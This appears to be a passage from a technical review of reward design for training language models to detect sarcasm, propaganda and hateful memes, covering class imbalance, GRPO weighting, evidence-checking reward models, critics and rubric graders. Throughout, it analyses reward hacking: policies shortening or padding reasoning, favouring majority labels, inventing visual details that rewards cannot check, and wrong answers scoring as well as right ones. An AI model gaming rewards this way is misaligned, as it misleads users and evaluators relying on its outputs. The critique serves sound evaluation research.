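### When one label is much more common

On the *iSarcasm* test tweets that outsiders also labelled, a policy that always answers "not sarcastic" without reading the tweets matches the writers' own labels 81% of the time. The majority vote of three outsiders who read every tweet matches those labels 83% of the time, a difference of only 11 tweets.

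Other measures separate the two easily. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of sarcastic and sincere tweets that are labelled correctly. *Macro-F1* calculates an F1 score for each label and averages them, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. For one label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the texts that correctly receive the label, $FP$ those that wrongly receive it, and $FN$ those that should have received it but didn't.

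| | Always "not sarcastic" | Outsiders' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 83% |
| Sarcastic tweets labelled correctly | 0% | 70% |
| Sincere tweets labelled correctly | 100% | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Propaganda data has the same problem. In *ProBel*, 72% of the English items contain no propaganda, so a model that always answers "no propaganda" is 72% accurate. Its macro-F1 is 0.419, compared with 0.735 for the fine-tuned model.

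A label-match reward is accuracy measured one answer at a time, so it favours the more common label whenever the policy is unsure. This test set has about 4.3 sincere tweets for every sarcastic one. If training data had the same mix, a clue would need to be more than 4.3 times as common in sarcastic tweets as in sincere ones before answering "sarcastic" earned more reward on average. If an opening "Great," were three times as common in sarcastic tweets, a policy with no other clue would earn more by calling such tweets sincere.

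Reporting macro-F1 exposes the problem but doesn't change the reward. Macro-F1 can't directly replace the label match as the reward, because it is calculated over a whole set of answers and GRPO needs a score for each one. The usual remedies change how much each training example counts or how often it appears.

*PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts information from what patients write, weights each training example by the rarest label it contains. In ordinary GRPO, such a weight has to multiply the advantage after the division by the standard deviation, because multiplying the reward has no effect. If a correct answer earns 5 points on a sarcastic tweet and 1 point on a sincere one, the mean and standard deviation of the sarcastic tweet's group are both five times as large, so the advantages are the same as without the weight. Training on more sarcastic tweets also works.

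Another option is to discard some of the common examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) found that well-chosen weights beat discarding when retraining only the last layer of a classifier, especially when data was scarce. But it also notes that most weighting schemes had failed on models flexible enough to fit every training example, while discarding still worked. Large language models are probably closer to that case.

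*Focal loss* is a remedy applied at the SFT stage that reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right with confidence. It multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example at 90% gets one twenty-fifth the weight of an example at 50%. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) used focal loss on tables in which as few as 3% of the rows were positive. Language models had been very accurate on these tables but poor at ranking positive rows above negative ones.

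Researchers can also add examples of the rare label. *GRASP* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a dataset with 4,940 sarcastic posts and only 75 sincere ones, and added 4,000 sincere posts from other sarcasm datasets, which raised the sincere share from 1.5% to 45%. But nearly all the sincere posts now come from different collections than the sarcastic ones, so a model could learn to recognize the collection instead of the sarcasm, just as the Ptáček dataset rewarded detecting Prague. BERT-base, a small model that saw the posts' text but not their images, reached 81% accuracy on the new dataset. The text may be enough to identify most of the sarcasm, but it would be worth checking whether it also reveals which collection a post came from.

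Each of these remedies favors one kind of error over another. A policy trained on equal numbers of each label will answer "sarcastic" whenever the clues even slightly favor that label, so it will raise many false alarms in a feed where sarcasm is rare. Its developers have to decide how many sincere remarks it may misread for each sarcastic one it catches.

### A five-part reward for memes

*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate reward on two collections of memes. Facebook's Hateful Memes has 11,040 English memes, each labelled hateful or not. ArMeme has 5,725 Arabic images, each labelled as propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other.

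They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that can process images. During the SFT warm-up, it learned to reproduce the gold labels, explanations written by GPT-4o, and reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written after seeing the correct labels. GRPO followed, with sixteen answers per meme. The reward had five parts, and each can be earned cheaply:

| Part | Weight | Full marks for | A cheap way to earn it |
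|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.35 | Reasoning, label and explanation in the right places | Fill the places with anything |
| Label | 0.35 | The gold label | Guess the most common label |
| Similarity | 0.12 | An explanation that matches the wording of the reference | Reuse phrases common in the references |
| Reasoning length | 0.10 | Reasoning of at least a minimum length | Pad |
| Explanation length | 0.08 | An explanation of 100 words | Pad or cut |

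An answer with the wrong label can still earn 0.53 for its format and lengths, plus some reward for similarity. GRPO reduces the effect of this because it only compares answers to the same meme. If all sixteen answers are well formed and some have the right label, the label accounts for most of the difference in their rewards.

When all sixteen responses are well formed and have the right label, though, they differ only in length and wording, and GRPO's scaling makes those small differences count as much as large ones. So on memes the policy already classifies correctly, GRPO mostly trains it to write 100 words that resemble GPT-4o's.

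The researchers added the term for reasoning length because the policy's answers had been getting shorter while its reward rose, especially on ArMeme. They call this reward hacking. The damage seems to have been modest, since adding the term raised macro-F1 on ArMeme from 0.577 to 0.597 but lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.6%. If a policy can drop most of its reasoning and classify memes about as well, much of that reasoning probably wasn't helping it classify them. The term also scores filler the same as reasoning of equal length.

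On Hateful Memes, the full method reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier system and 79.2% after the SFT warm-up alone. It classified 42 more of the 2,000 test memes correctly than the earlier system did.

On ArMeme, macro-F1 was 0.536 for the earlier system, 0.54 after SFT, 0.597 after GRPO and 0.612 after a further stage without human labels. Nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but it depended on the SFT warm-up. GRPO applied directly to the original model had a macro-F1 of 0.332, even though its accuracy was 70.9%. That accuracy is only about five percentage points higher than a model would get by answering "not propaganda" every time, because 66% of the test images have that label. One image classifier in the comparison had exactly the scores that constant answer would produce, an accuracy of 65.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.198.

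On ArMeme, classifiers that Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned to output only a label did at least as well as the GRPO models by some measures. The best one had an accuracy of 76.6%, about 4 points above any of the GRPO models, and another matched GRPO's macro-F1 of 0.597. On Hateful Memes the classifiers reached only 78.0%. For Arabic propaganda, then, the main reasons to use GRPO are the explanation that comes with the label and the small gain from the last stage.

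That last stage used 2,000 unlabelled memes from each domain on which the model's answers partly disagreed. An answer earned the label reward if it matched the majority of the model's sixteen sampled answers. This raised macro-F1 on ArMeme by 0.015. In terms of test images, the model correctly identified about five more pieces of propaganda, two more non-memes and one more "other", but about six fewer images that were not propaganda. The improvement was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the results come from a single training run.

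On Hateful Memes, the same stage made the model worse at finding hate. It caught 72.9% of the hateful memes before the stage and 64.4% after, missing about 64 more. Accuracy hardly changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%, because the model also correctly labelled about 59 more harmless memes. The researchers suggest that with only two labels, a small lean towards "not hateful" easily becomes a majority and then reinforces itself. They also note that the unlabelled English memes came from different datasets than the test memes, so the number of labels may not be the main cause.

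### Rewarding the right passage or region

Asking the policy to point to the evidence makes guessing harder. "Is this sarcastic?" has only two answers, but a sentence contains many possible phrases and an image contains many possible regions. Wan and colleagues trained models to identify both the phrase and the region. In one of their examples, the text "soooo expected. not" accompanies a photograph of a plane flying dangerously low. The correct answer is the label "sarcastic", that phrase, and a box around the plane.

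Their reward gives the label a weight of only 0.15, the format 0.05, and the phrase and the box 0.4 each. A phrase must match the annotated one exactly to earn any reward. The box earns partial credit by *intersection over union*, the area that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted box that contains the annotated box around the plane but has twice its area scores 0.5. A further penalty, weighted at 0.3, applies to surplus boxes, overlong reasoning and copying out the whole sentence. Without it, a policy could draw boxes around everything to increase its chance of a match.

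In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, adding this reinforcement learning stage to supervised fine-tuning raised detection accuracy from 73.3% to 78.5%. The model's average precision for boxes, a standard measure of how well they fit, rose from 34.2 to 41.3. The share of exactly matching phrases fell from 46.5% to 43.2%, even though the training rewarded exact matches.

The fall is probably an artefact. The exact-match scores are higher than the partial word overlap scores, which should be impossible unless a blank answer counts as an exact match for a sincere post, which has no target phrase. In that case, a model could score 41% by calling every post sincere. The reported precision and recall imply that the model correctly labelled about 411 sincere posts before the reinforcement learning stage and 318 after it. Without those blanks, it had exact matches on roughly 23% of the sarcastic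 posts before and 30% after. So the model got better at finding phrases, but it also called nearly twice as many sincere posts sarcastic. Averaging the phrase score over sarcastic and sincere posts hides both changes.

The weights also affected detection accuracy, which fell from 78.5% to 75.1% when the researchers tripled the weight on the label to 0.45 and reduced the weights on the phrase and the box. Perhaps having to locate the target helps a model judge whether there is one. But equal weights gave 78.7%, so there is little evidence for any particular balance.

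Exact matching suits answers that are either right or wrong, but some answers can be partly right. *Minerva* (2026), a cybersecurity paper, uses exact matches for single labels, partial credit for labels arranged in a hierarchy, and the overlap between the predicted and correct sets when several labels apply. The 23 propaganda techniques in *ProBel* fall into six broader categories, so a similar reward could give partial credit for the wrong technique in the right category. It could also score overlap when a passage uses several techniques.

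*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* gives partial credit for passages. Its method, ReCoT, isn't reinforcement learning, because the model's parameters never change. It is a search for good worked examples, guided by human labels:

1. A language model reasons about each training article and marks the passages it considers propaganda.
2. For each article, the program picks two other articles' reasoning as examples and asks the model to try again.
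3. If the new passages overlap better with the human annotations, the new reasoning replaces the old and becomes more likely to serve as an example.
4. After 25 rounds, the program puts a few pieces of the surviving reasoning into the prompt for each new article.

The score in the third step could equally serve as a GRPO reward. It uses the *longest common subsequence*, or LCS, the longest series of words that appears in both passages in the same order, with gaps allowed. For predicted passages $S_p$ and annotated passages $S_g$, precision and recall are

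$$P = \frac{1}{|S_p|}\sum_{p \in S_p}\max_{g \in S_g}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)}{|p|}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{g \in S_g}\max_{p \in S_p}\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)}{|g|},$$

and the final score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. In one article, the annotators marked an eleven-word accusation that an organisation was misleading people about a policy. The model marked the same words and nine more, "and asked them to show proof for that claim". Counting in words, recall is 1 and precision is 11/20, so the score is 0.71. An exact-match reward would have given it nothing, the same as for marking the wrong paragraph.

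Partial credit is more forgiving, but it creates other ways to inflate the score. The formula lets any number of predictions match the same annotated passage, so a policy that has high confidence in one passage and low confidence in another could mark several overlapping pieces of the first. This would raise its average precision and reduce the effect of a mistake on the second. A reward based on this formula should therefore let each annotated passage match only one prediction.

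The researchers tested ReCoT on 1,266 news articles about two political controversies in India, with 3,922 marked passages. Its best average score across the 20 techniques was 0.364, compared with 0.263 for the same model without examples and 0.412 after SFT. The gap with SFT was wider when techniques were weighted by how often they occur, with ReCoT scoring 0.347 and SFT 0.538. On the 2020 propaganda corpus, ReCoT's best average was 0.200, no better than prompting a model with one ordinary example. Preferring examples with improved reasoning didn't clearly help, since choosing examples at random scored up to 0.378 on the Indian articles.

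The human annotators' agreement of 0.63 isn't directly comparable with ReCoT's scores. It comes from 20 articles that deliberately included borderline cases, which would lower it, and it counts only unbroken stretches of shared text, which is stricter than allowing gaps. Still, if one trained annotator's markings were the answer key for those articles, another trained annotator would lose more than a third of the reward.

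## Rewarding the reasons behind a reading

A label-match reward is the same whether the policy detected the irony or made up a reason for calling the text ironic. Rewarding the reasons as well requires a grader that can distinguish these cases, and several groups have tried to train one for sarcasm.

### Right labels with invented reasons

Models that process audio often justify calling a line sarcastic by citing a tone of voice that has little to do with sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on English sitcom clips and Chinese stand-up comedy. When the larger model received the audio as well as the transcript, it missed less sarcasm but called more sincere lines sarcastic. These extra false positives made up 9.8% of the English clips and 8.6% of the Chinese ones. In one of them, the model reasoned that a "high-pitched, drawn-out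 tone" contradicted the words. But in the English clips, sarcastic lines were on average lower in pitch than sincere ones.

The researchers tested whether pitch was causing the errors by taking sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raising the pitch by 8.8% and lengthening the pauses. The models then classified 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Chinese clips as sarcastic, depending on the model and the type of audio. One model described the voice in an edited Chinese clip as "light, cheerful, amused" when given the full recording, but as "strained, high-pitched, forced laughter" when a filter had made the words unintelligible. The pitch was the same both times, so the model may have fitted its description to its classification. Some of the new classifications may be reasonable, though, because Chen and colleagues cite research in which similar changes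 made people hear more sarcasm.

Models can be just as unreliable with images. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) paired each of 1,000 images with a sarcastic caption, a literal description, and a description of a different but similar image. LLaVA, a small model, correctly called 86% of the mismatched descriptions not sarcastic, but only 9% after the researchers added a few words about writing that wasn't in the image. Asking LLaVA to reason step by step didn't help it tell sarcasm from mismatch. It recognised 97% of the sarcastic captions instead of 63%, but its accuracy on the mismatched descriptions fell from 86% to 30%.

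This weakness may fade as models improve. None of the four small models in the main test classified all three captions correctly for more than 26% of images, but a newer model with 32 billion parameters did so for 64%. Human annotators did so for 68% of a smaller sample. Differences in writing style make these scores hard to interpret, because the sarcastic captions came from social media and models wrote the others. False positives were also the main error in *SEVADE* (2025), which detects irony from text alone.

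A program can check some evidence against human annotations, as Wan and colleagues did with boxes and phrases. But annotators can't mark in advance every tone of voice or cultural reference that a model might cite. Checking those takes a grader that can judge evidence it hasn't seen before.

### Three reward models for language, context and emotion

A *generative reward model* writes out its assessment of an answer before scoring it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) developed the approach for mathematics and algorithmic problems in *Generative Verifiers*. Their model predicts its verdict as the next word in the text, and the probability of that word is the score. Using it to pick the best of several solutions raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 73% to 93.4%.

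*Sarcasm-R1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to sarcasm. It used separate reward models for language, context and emotion, because research on human cognition suggests that people draw on all three to understand sarcasm. For "Great, another two-hour meeting", a good rationale might cite the word "Great", the fact that few people enjoy long meetings, and the contrast between the praise and the meeting.

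The reward models learned from pairs of rationales, which the researchers produced in four steps:

1. GPT-4o received a text along with its gold label, and explained why the text was or wasn't sarcastic in terms of language, context and emotion.
2. GPT-4o then wrote deliberately worse rationales from altered prompts. Some prompts added irrelevant content, some left out important information, and others mixed up the three topics.
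3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max compared the good and bad rationales. A pair survived only if all three models preferred the good one, which eliminated 80% of the pairs.
4. People reviewed the remaining pairs, mainly to check that the emotional contrast made sense.

Yang and colleagues were strict about the pairs because their reward models only need to learn which of two rationales is better. Each model first learned by SFT to write a comparison and then answer "First" or "Second", with every pair shown in both orders. GRPO then rewarded it for choosing the intended rationale. To score a new pair, the model writes $K$ separate comparisons $v_1, \ldots, v_K$, and the score is the average probability of "First":

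$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{First} \mid \text{text, pair}, v_i).$$

The researchers used $K = 16$ comparisons, which raised the reward models' accuracy to about 94%, from about 85% with one comparison. Using 32 made little further difference. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, but a model that consistently misreads a text will be wrong in most of its comparisons.

The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, spends about 50 steps learning the required format, then trains on its reasons alone. Each reward model compares the policy's rationale with a default one, presumably the good rationale from GPT-4o. The policy receives 0.5 for each comparison it wins, regardless of the margin.

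The last stage adds the label to the score. A correct label earns 1.5, and each lost comparison subtracts 0.5. A correct label with three losing rationales therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong label with three winning ones. The process takes a lot of compute, since each prompt requires 384 written judgements (eight answers × three reward models × sixteen comparisons).

The table gives accuracy on five datasets, including results with one reward model removed:

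| Dataset | All three reward models | No language | No context | No emotion | Best earlier detector | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh (tweets) | 87.3% | 80.9% | 86.1% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 84.5% |
| SARC (Reddit, politics) | 79.2% | 75.1% | 77.9% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| IAC-V2 (online debates) | 85.6% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 78.4% |
| iSarcasm (tweets) | 85.4% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
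| SemEval-2018 (tweets) | 82.1% | 80.2% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The policy was the most accurate on every dataset, beating the best earlier sarcasm detector by 1 to 2 points. The general models in the comparison, GPT-4o and the three judges, all date from 2024, so the results don't show that a small trained model can beat a current general model.

Removing the emotion reward model reduced accuracy the most on average, by 4.9 points, compared with 3.8 for language and 2.5 for context, and Yang and colleagues conclude that emotional contrast is at the core of sarcasm. But the language reward model mattered most on Ghosh, and the context reward model mattered most on IAC-V2. The researchers repeated the language and emotion ablations eight times on iSarcasm and Ghosh, and the difference between the two ablations was significant only on iSarcasm.

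The paper also reports macro-F1, but many of those scores are too low to be consistent with the accuracies. For example, accuracy on IAC-V2 without the context reward model was 80.7%. If half the test posts are sarcastic, as in the dataset as a whole, macro-F1 must be at least 80 out of 100, but the paper gives 74.3.

A bigger problem is that no run kept the label reward and dropped all three reward models. The ablations suggest that each reward model contributes something when the other two are present, but they can't show how much better the whole system is than ordinary RLVR. The nearest comparison is a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT, which was 7 to 14 points less accurate. But that model came from an older generation than the policy, so the base model and the training method both differ.

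The reward for reasons may also partly reward the label. If GPT-4o wrote the default rationale, that rationale supports the gold label. To win the comparison with a rationale for the other label, the policy would have to write a better one than a larger model that had been given the answer.

### Checking what the model claims to see and hear

Li and colleagues trained a reward model to check whether cited evidence is in a video clip. They used MUStARD++ and MCSD, the same sitcom and stand-up collections that Chen and colleagues used. A 30-billion-parameter teacher model analysed each training clip eight times. Each time, it described the evidence in the words, the sound and the picture separately, then combined it and gave a verdict. Unlike GPT-4o in Yang and colleagues' method, the teacher wasn't given the correct label.

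The researchers used SFT to train a smaller model, which would become the policy, on the teacher's complete analyses that had the right verdict. For 10% of the sitcom clips and 12% of the stand-up clips, none of the teacher's eight attempts qualified, so the SFT data had no examples for those clips. They trained the reward model on analyses with both right and wrong verdicts, because the wrong ones were also useful examples.

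Two judge models scored each description of evidence as unreliable (1), partially reliable (2) or reliable (3). The researchers kept a score only if both judges agreed on it, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model to predict these scores. They left the gold label, the verdict and the section combining the evidence out of its input so that its scores would depend on the evidence itself.

The total reward for an answer is

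$$R = R_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,\alpha(p)\,R_{\text{evidence}}.$$

If the label is correct and all three descriptions are present, the evidence reward is

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m}\frac{s_m - 1}{2},$$

where $s_m$ is the score for words, sound or picture. Otherwise it is 0. This condition, or *gate*, stops good evidence from making up for a wrong answer. The multiplier $\alpha(p)$ depends on the fraction $p$ of training completed. It is 0 for the first half, rises steadily to 1 over the next tenth, and then stays there.

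Once the evidence reward is at full weight, a correct, well-formed answer receives between 1.1 and 1.2, while a wrong one receives 0.1 however accurate its descriptions are. The evidence reward therefore has no effect when all eight answers to a clip are wrong, and it matters most when all eight are correct, because GRPO then magnifies the small differences between them.

The published F1 scores for each label determine the number of errors among the 181 sitcom clips and the 406 stand-up clips.

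| Training | Sitcom macro-F1 | Missed sarcasm | False positives | Stand-up macro-F1 | Missed sarcasm | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.05 | 25 | 31 | 69.82 | 78 | 41 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 70.16 | 25 | 29 | 75.93 | 50 | 47 |
| SFT, then GRPO with evidence reward | 72.13 | 15 | 35 | 77.09 | 33 | 60 |

GRPO with the evidence reward classified a net four more clips correctly than plain GRPO on each dataset. Neither gain was statistically significant, and each result comes from a single training run. On the stand-up clips, both versions of GRPO were significantly more accurate than SFT. No difference on the sitcom clips was significant, and a support vector machine, a much older and simpler classifier, scored 70.14 there.

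Li and colleagues warn that the gate rewards a correct label a second time, which might explain some of the gain. But GRPO's scaling should cancel any bonus that all the correct answers in a group share.

The evidence reward also made the policy more likely to predict sarcasm. Compared with plain GRPO, it missed 17 fewer sarcastic stand-up clips but misclassified 13 more sincere ones. That is slightly fewer errors overall, but if there were four sincere lines for every sarcastic one, the evidence reward would lead to more errors than plain GRPO on both datasets.

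There is better evidence that the descriptions improved. The reward model's average score for visual evidence on the sitcom clips rose from 42.5 to 88.4 out of 100, but training had optimised for that score. Li and colleagues therefore asked three people to compare descriptions for 50 clips from each dataset, without knowing which system wrote them. For visual evidence in the sitcoms, 55.3% of judgements favoured the policy with the evidence reward, 14.0% favoured plain GRPO, and the rest were ties. For stand-up, the figures were 41.3% and 16.7%. Both differences were significant. Judgements of text and audio were more even, with many ties.

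A model can avoid inventing visual evidence by reporting that there is none. On the sitcom clips, the share of visual descriptions that reported none rose from 58% with plain GRPO to 78% with the evidence reward. This may partly explain why people preferred the new descriptions of those clips, but on the stand-up clips the share fell from 63% to 47% and people still preferred the new descriptions.

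Accurate evidence can support more than one reading, so checking its accuracy may not settle which is right. In one sarcastic stand-up clip, a comedian describes trying not to lecture someone while admitting he really wants to. All three versions of the policy mentioned his exaggerated intonation and expressive gestures. The SFT and plain GRPO versions took these as ordinary comic exaggeration, while the version with the evidence reward took them as signs of irony.

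### A critic that asks for a rewrite

A grader can also explain what is wrong with an answer and let the policy try again. In *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a policy drafts an analysis of a post that combines an image with text. A second model, the critic, scores the draft from 0 to 2 and writes a few sentences of feedback. The policy then writes a new analysis from scratch.

The researchers chose a separate critic because earlier work had found that models are bad at correcting their own reasoning. Their results on MMSD2.0, a collection of Twitter posts, support this. The policy's first drafts had an F1 of 81.1 out of 100. Rewriting without feedback lowered it to 75.9, while feedback from a critic trained only with SFT raised it to 81.5. After reinforcement learning, the critic's feedback raised it to 83.1.

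But the critic is rewarded mainly for judging whether the draft's label is correct. For a score $s$ of 0, 1 or 2, it earns $s - 1$ if the label is correct and $1 - s$ if it is wrong. It also gains a point if its feedback leads the policy to correct a wrong label, and loses one if the feedback leads the policy to replace a correct label with a wrong one. The critic's prompt includes a warning that a correct conclusion does not guarantee a high score, but the best scoring strategy is still to give 2 to every draft with the right label and 0 to every other draft, regardless of their reasoning.

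The critic may therefore work largely as a second sarcasm classifier. In one example, its feedback begins with the judgment that the draft "incorrectly identifies sarcasm where none exists", which gives the policy the critic's answer. One could test this by giving the policy only the critic's verdict on whether the label is right. If that helped as much as the full feedback, the written criticism would be adding little.

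Another example shows how feedback could encourage the policy to invent details. A post thanks someone for "the wonderful ride" above a photograph taken inside a train. The draft correctly identified the post as sarcastic, but the critic's feedback called for visual details, such as a crowded space, worn seats or an uncomfortable posture. The revised analysis describes a cramped carriage with little legroom. Xu and colleagues present this as better reasoning, and the carriage may well be cramped. But none of the rewards for the revision depends on whether the details are in the photograph, so made-up details would have earned just as much.

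The policy's reward for revisions adds a point for correcting a wrong draft and subtracts one for making a correct draft wrong. These adjustments should have almost no effect, because GRPO compares revisions of the same draft with each other. Well-formed revisions of a wrong draft earn 3 points if correct and 1 if incorrect, while those of a correct draft earn 2 and 0. The gap is 2 points in both cases. Without the adjustments it would be 1, but GRPO's scaling cancels that difference.

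Removing the term lowered the final F1 by 0.5 on MMSD2.0 and 1.0 on MMSD, an older version of the dataset, but differences of that size may be due to chance. Removing the critic's score from the reward for drafts lowered it by only 0.7 and 0.4, respectively.

Revision also increased false positives on unfamiliar data. On a set of Reddit posts, the reported precision and recall imply that it found about 9 more sarcastic posts but wrongly flagged about 24 more sincere ones. F1 fell from 84.8 to 83.7.

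### What filtering by agreement removes

Yang et al. and Li et al. both trained their reward models only on cases where the judges agreed. This is a sensible way to remove noise, since a reward model can't learn much from arbitrary labels. But it also removes difficult cases and can make the reward model look more reliable than it is.

Yang and colleagues' filter kept a pair only when all three judges picked the intended rationale. It kept 20% of the pairs, and would have kept 12.5% if the judges had guessed at random. The judges' average accuracy was therefore at most 73%, even though one rationale in each pair was deliberately bad. Many of the bad rationales may have been nearly as good as the good ones, or the judges may have been poor at telling them apart.

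The reward models' 94% accuracy may therefore overstate how well they judge unfiltered pairs, since Yang and colleagues don't state where the test pairs came from. If the test pairs had passed the same filter, and the models could only guess on pairs that the filter removes, the models' accuracy on all the original pairs would be 0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 59%. The true figure could be much higher, but a test on filtered pairs can't show that.

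The reward models learned to recognise rationales with missing or irrelevant content, but a competent policy will mostly avoid such obvious faults during its own training. Many of the bad examples probably also argued for the correct label, since they came from altered versions of a prompt that stated it. A persuasive argument for the wrong label may therefore be unlike anything in the reward models' training data.

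In Li and colleagues' data, the two visual judges, InternVL and Molmo, gave the same score to only 43.2% of the sitcom descriptions and 32.0% of the stand-up descriptions. Much of the disagreement came from different standards. InternVL rated 81% of the stand-up descriptions as reliable, while Molmo rated only 26% as reliable. The agreement rates imply that InternVL also rated as reliable nearly every description that Molmo did.

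As a result, the filter removed most of the intermediate cases. Molmo rated 49% of the stand-up descriptions as partially reliable, but both judges gave that score to only about 3%. Of the visual scores the filter kept, 82% were "reliable". The reward model was thus trained on few examples of evidence that is real but overstated, such as an ordinary smile described as a sneer. Its validation macro-F1 of about 80 for visual evidence also covers only descriptions on which the judges agreed.

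Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The audio judges gave the same score to 77% of the sitcom descriptions and 82% of the stand-up descriptions, but they could be wrong in the same way about what sarcasm sounds like. Chen and colleagues tested their changes in pitch and pauses on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from a different developer, and its verdict changed to sarcastic on 5% to 17% of the clips.

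None of the three sarcasm papers reports how its grader performs on texts that divide human readers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that majority-vote labels hide this disagreement and suggest using soft labels instead. The problem is clearest with rationales written to support a known label. Suppose the meeting remark has the gold label "not sarcastic" because a consultant who bills by the hour wrote it. GPT-4o's "good" rationale would explain why the remark is sincere, and a policy that made a reasonable case for irony from the same five words would probably lose the comparison.

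## Grading free-text interpretations with rubrics and comparisons

Yang and colleagues' method for sarcasm still relied on gold labels, because GPT-4o had to be given the correct label before it could argue for that label. Many useful answers have no label. A policy might have to explain why a passage is ironic, describe what "slashed" implies that "trimmed" doesn't, or write a sarcastic reply. Two good answers to the same prompt may share almost no words.

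One way around the problem is to create labels. *MetaphorStar* (2026) trains a model to understand images with an implied meaning by turning interpretations of them into true-or-false questions, so that GRPO can reward correct answers. A similar question about the minister's budget might be whether "slashed" makes the minister sound more careful than "trimmed". Using several questions makes guessing harder, since a guesser has only a 3% chance of getting five independent ones right. However, the reward covers only the final answer and the format, not the interpretation the policy writes first.

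### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with weights. A *model judge*, a general language model prompted to grade answers, checks an answer against the list. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, in which each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

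Gunjal and colleagues turned atomic rubrics into rewards for reinforcement learning. Suppose a prompt has $k$ criteria with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_k$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

RLVR is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches the reference". A program can check that criterion, but most rubric criteria need a judge to interpret the answer. In a second version of the method, the judge gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

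The experiments covered medicine and science, not irony or connotation. For each of about 20,000 prompts per field, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini then graded answers from the model being trained, which had 7 billion parameters. The single-score version did best overall. Compared with a judge that gave scores without a rubric or a reference, it improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may come from the trained model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, even if they aren't better. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this problem.

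A further experiment on HealthBench helps to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

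Showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric added 7.8 points. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference was about as good as a reference without a rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric as significantly better. Much of the benefit therefore depends on someone first writing a good answer. For connotation, someone has to decide what "slashed" implies before a model can turn that judgment into criteria.

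In another set of runs, weighting the criteria did not improve the score. Rubrics with labels such as "essential" and "optional" led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for rubrics without them. Using only the essential criteria led to a lower score of 34.9%.

### A rubric for "slashed" and "trimmed"

The rubric and answers below are a constructed example. The prompt is a question about what "the minister slashed the budget" implies that "the minister trimmed the budget" doesn't. The weights are those Gunjal and colleagues used: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

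Answer A is short and correct: "'Slashed' makes the cut sound larger and suggests that the writer thinks it did harm. 'Trimmed' makes it sound small and sensible."

Answer B is correct but incomplete: "'Slashed' suggests a big cut and 'trimmed' a small one."

Answer C is fluent but wrong. It reads, "'Slashed' suggests a deeper cut than 'trimmed'. It brings to mind a blade, while 'trimmed' brings to mind somebody tidying a hedge. That makes 'slashed' the kinder word, because one clean stroke hurts less than endless snipping, although people who depend on the budget may hear it differently."

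| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that "slashed" suggests a larger cut | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says that "slashed" presents the cut less favourably | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Connects the difference to the images behind the verbs | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Notes that readers may react differently | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Doesn't claim to know the true size of the cut | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
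| Reward | | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Answer C gets the main point backwards but gets the same score as answer A. If GRPO sampled only these three answers, A and C would each have an advantage of +0.71 and B would have −1.41. Training would therefore make C's wrong explanation more likely and B's incomplete but accurate one less likely.

A small change in wording makes the result worse. If the second criterion were "explains which verb is kinder to the minister", answer C would meet all five criteria and earn 1.00 even though its explanation is incorrect, while A would stay at 0.74. A criterion has to specify the right content, because a judge that checks only whether an answer covers a topic will accept any confident claim about it.

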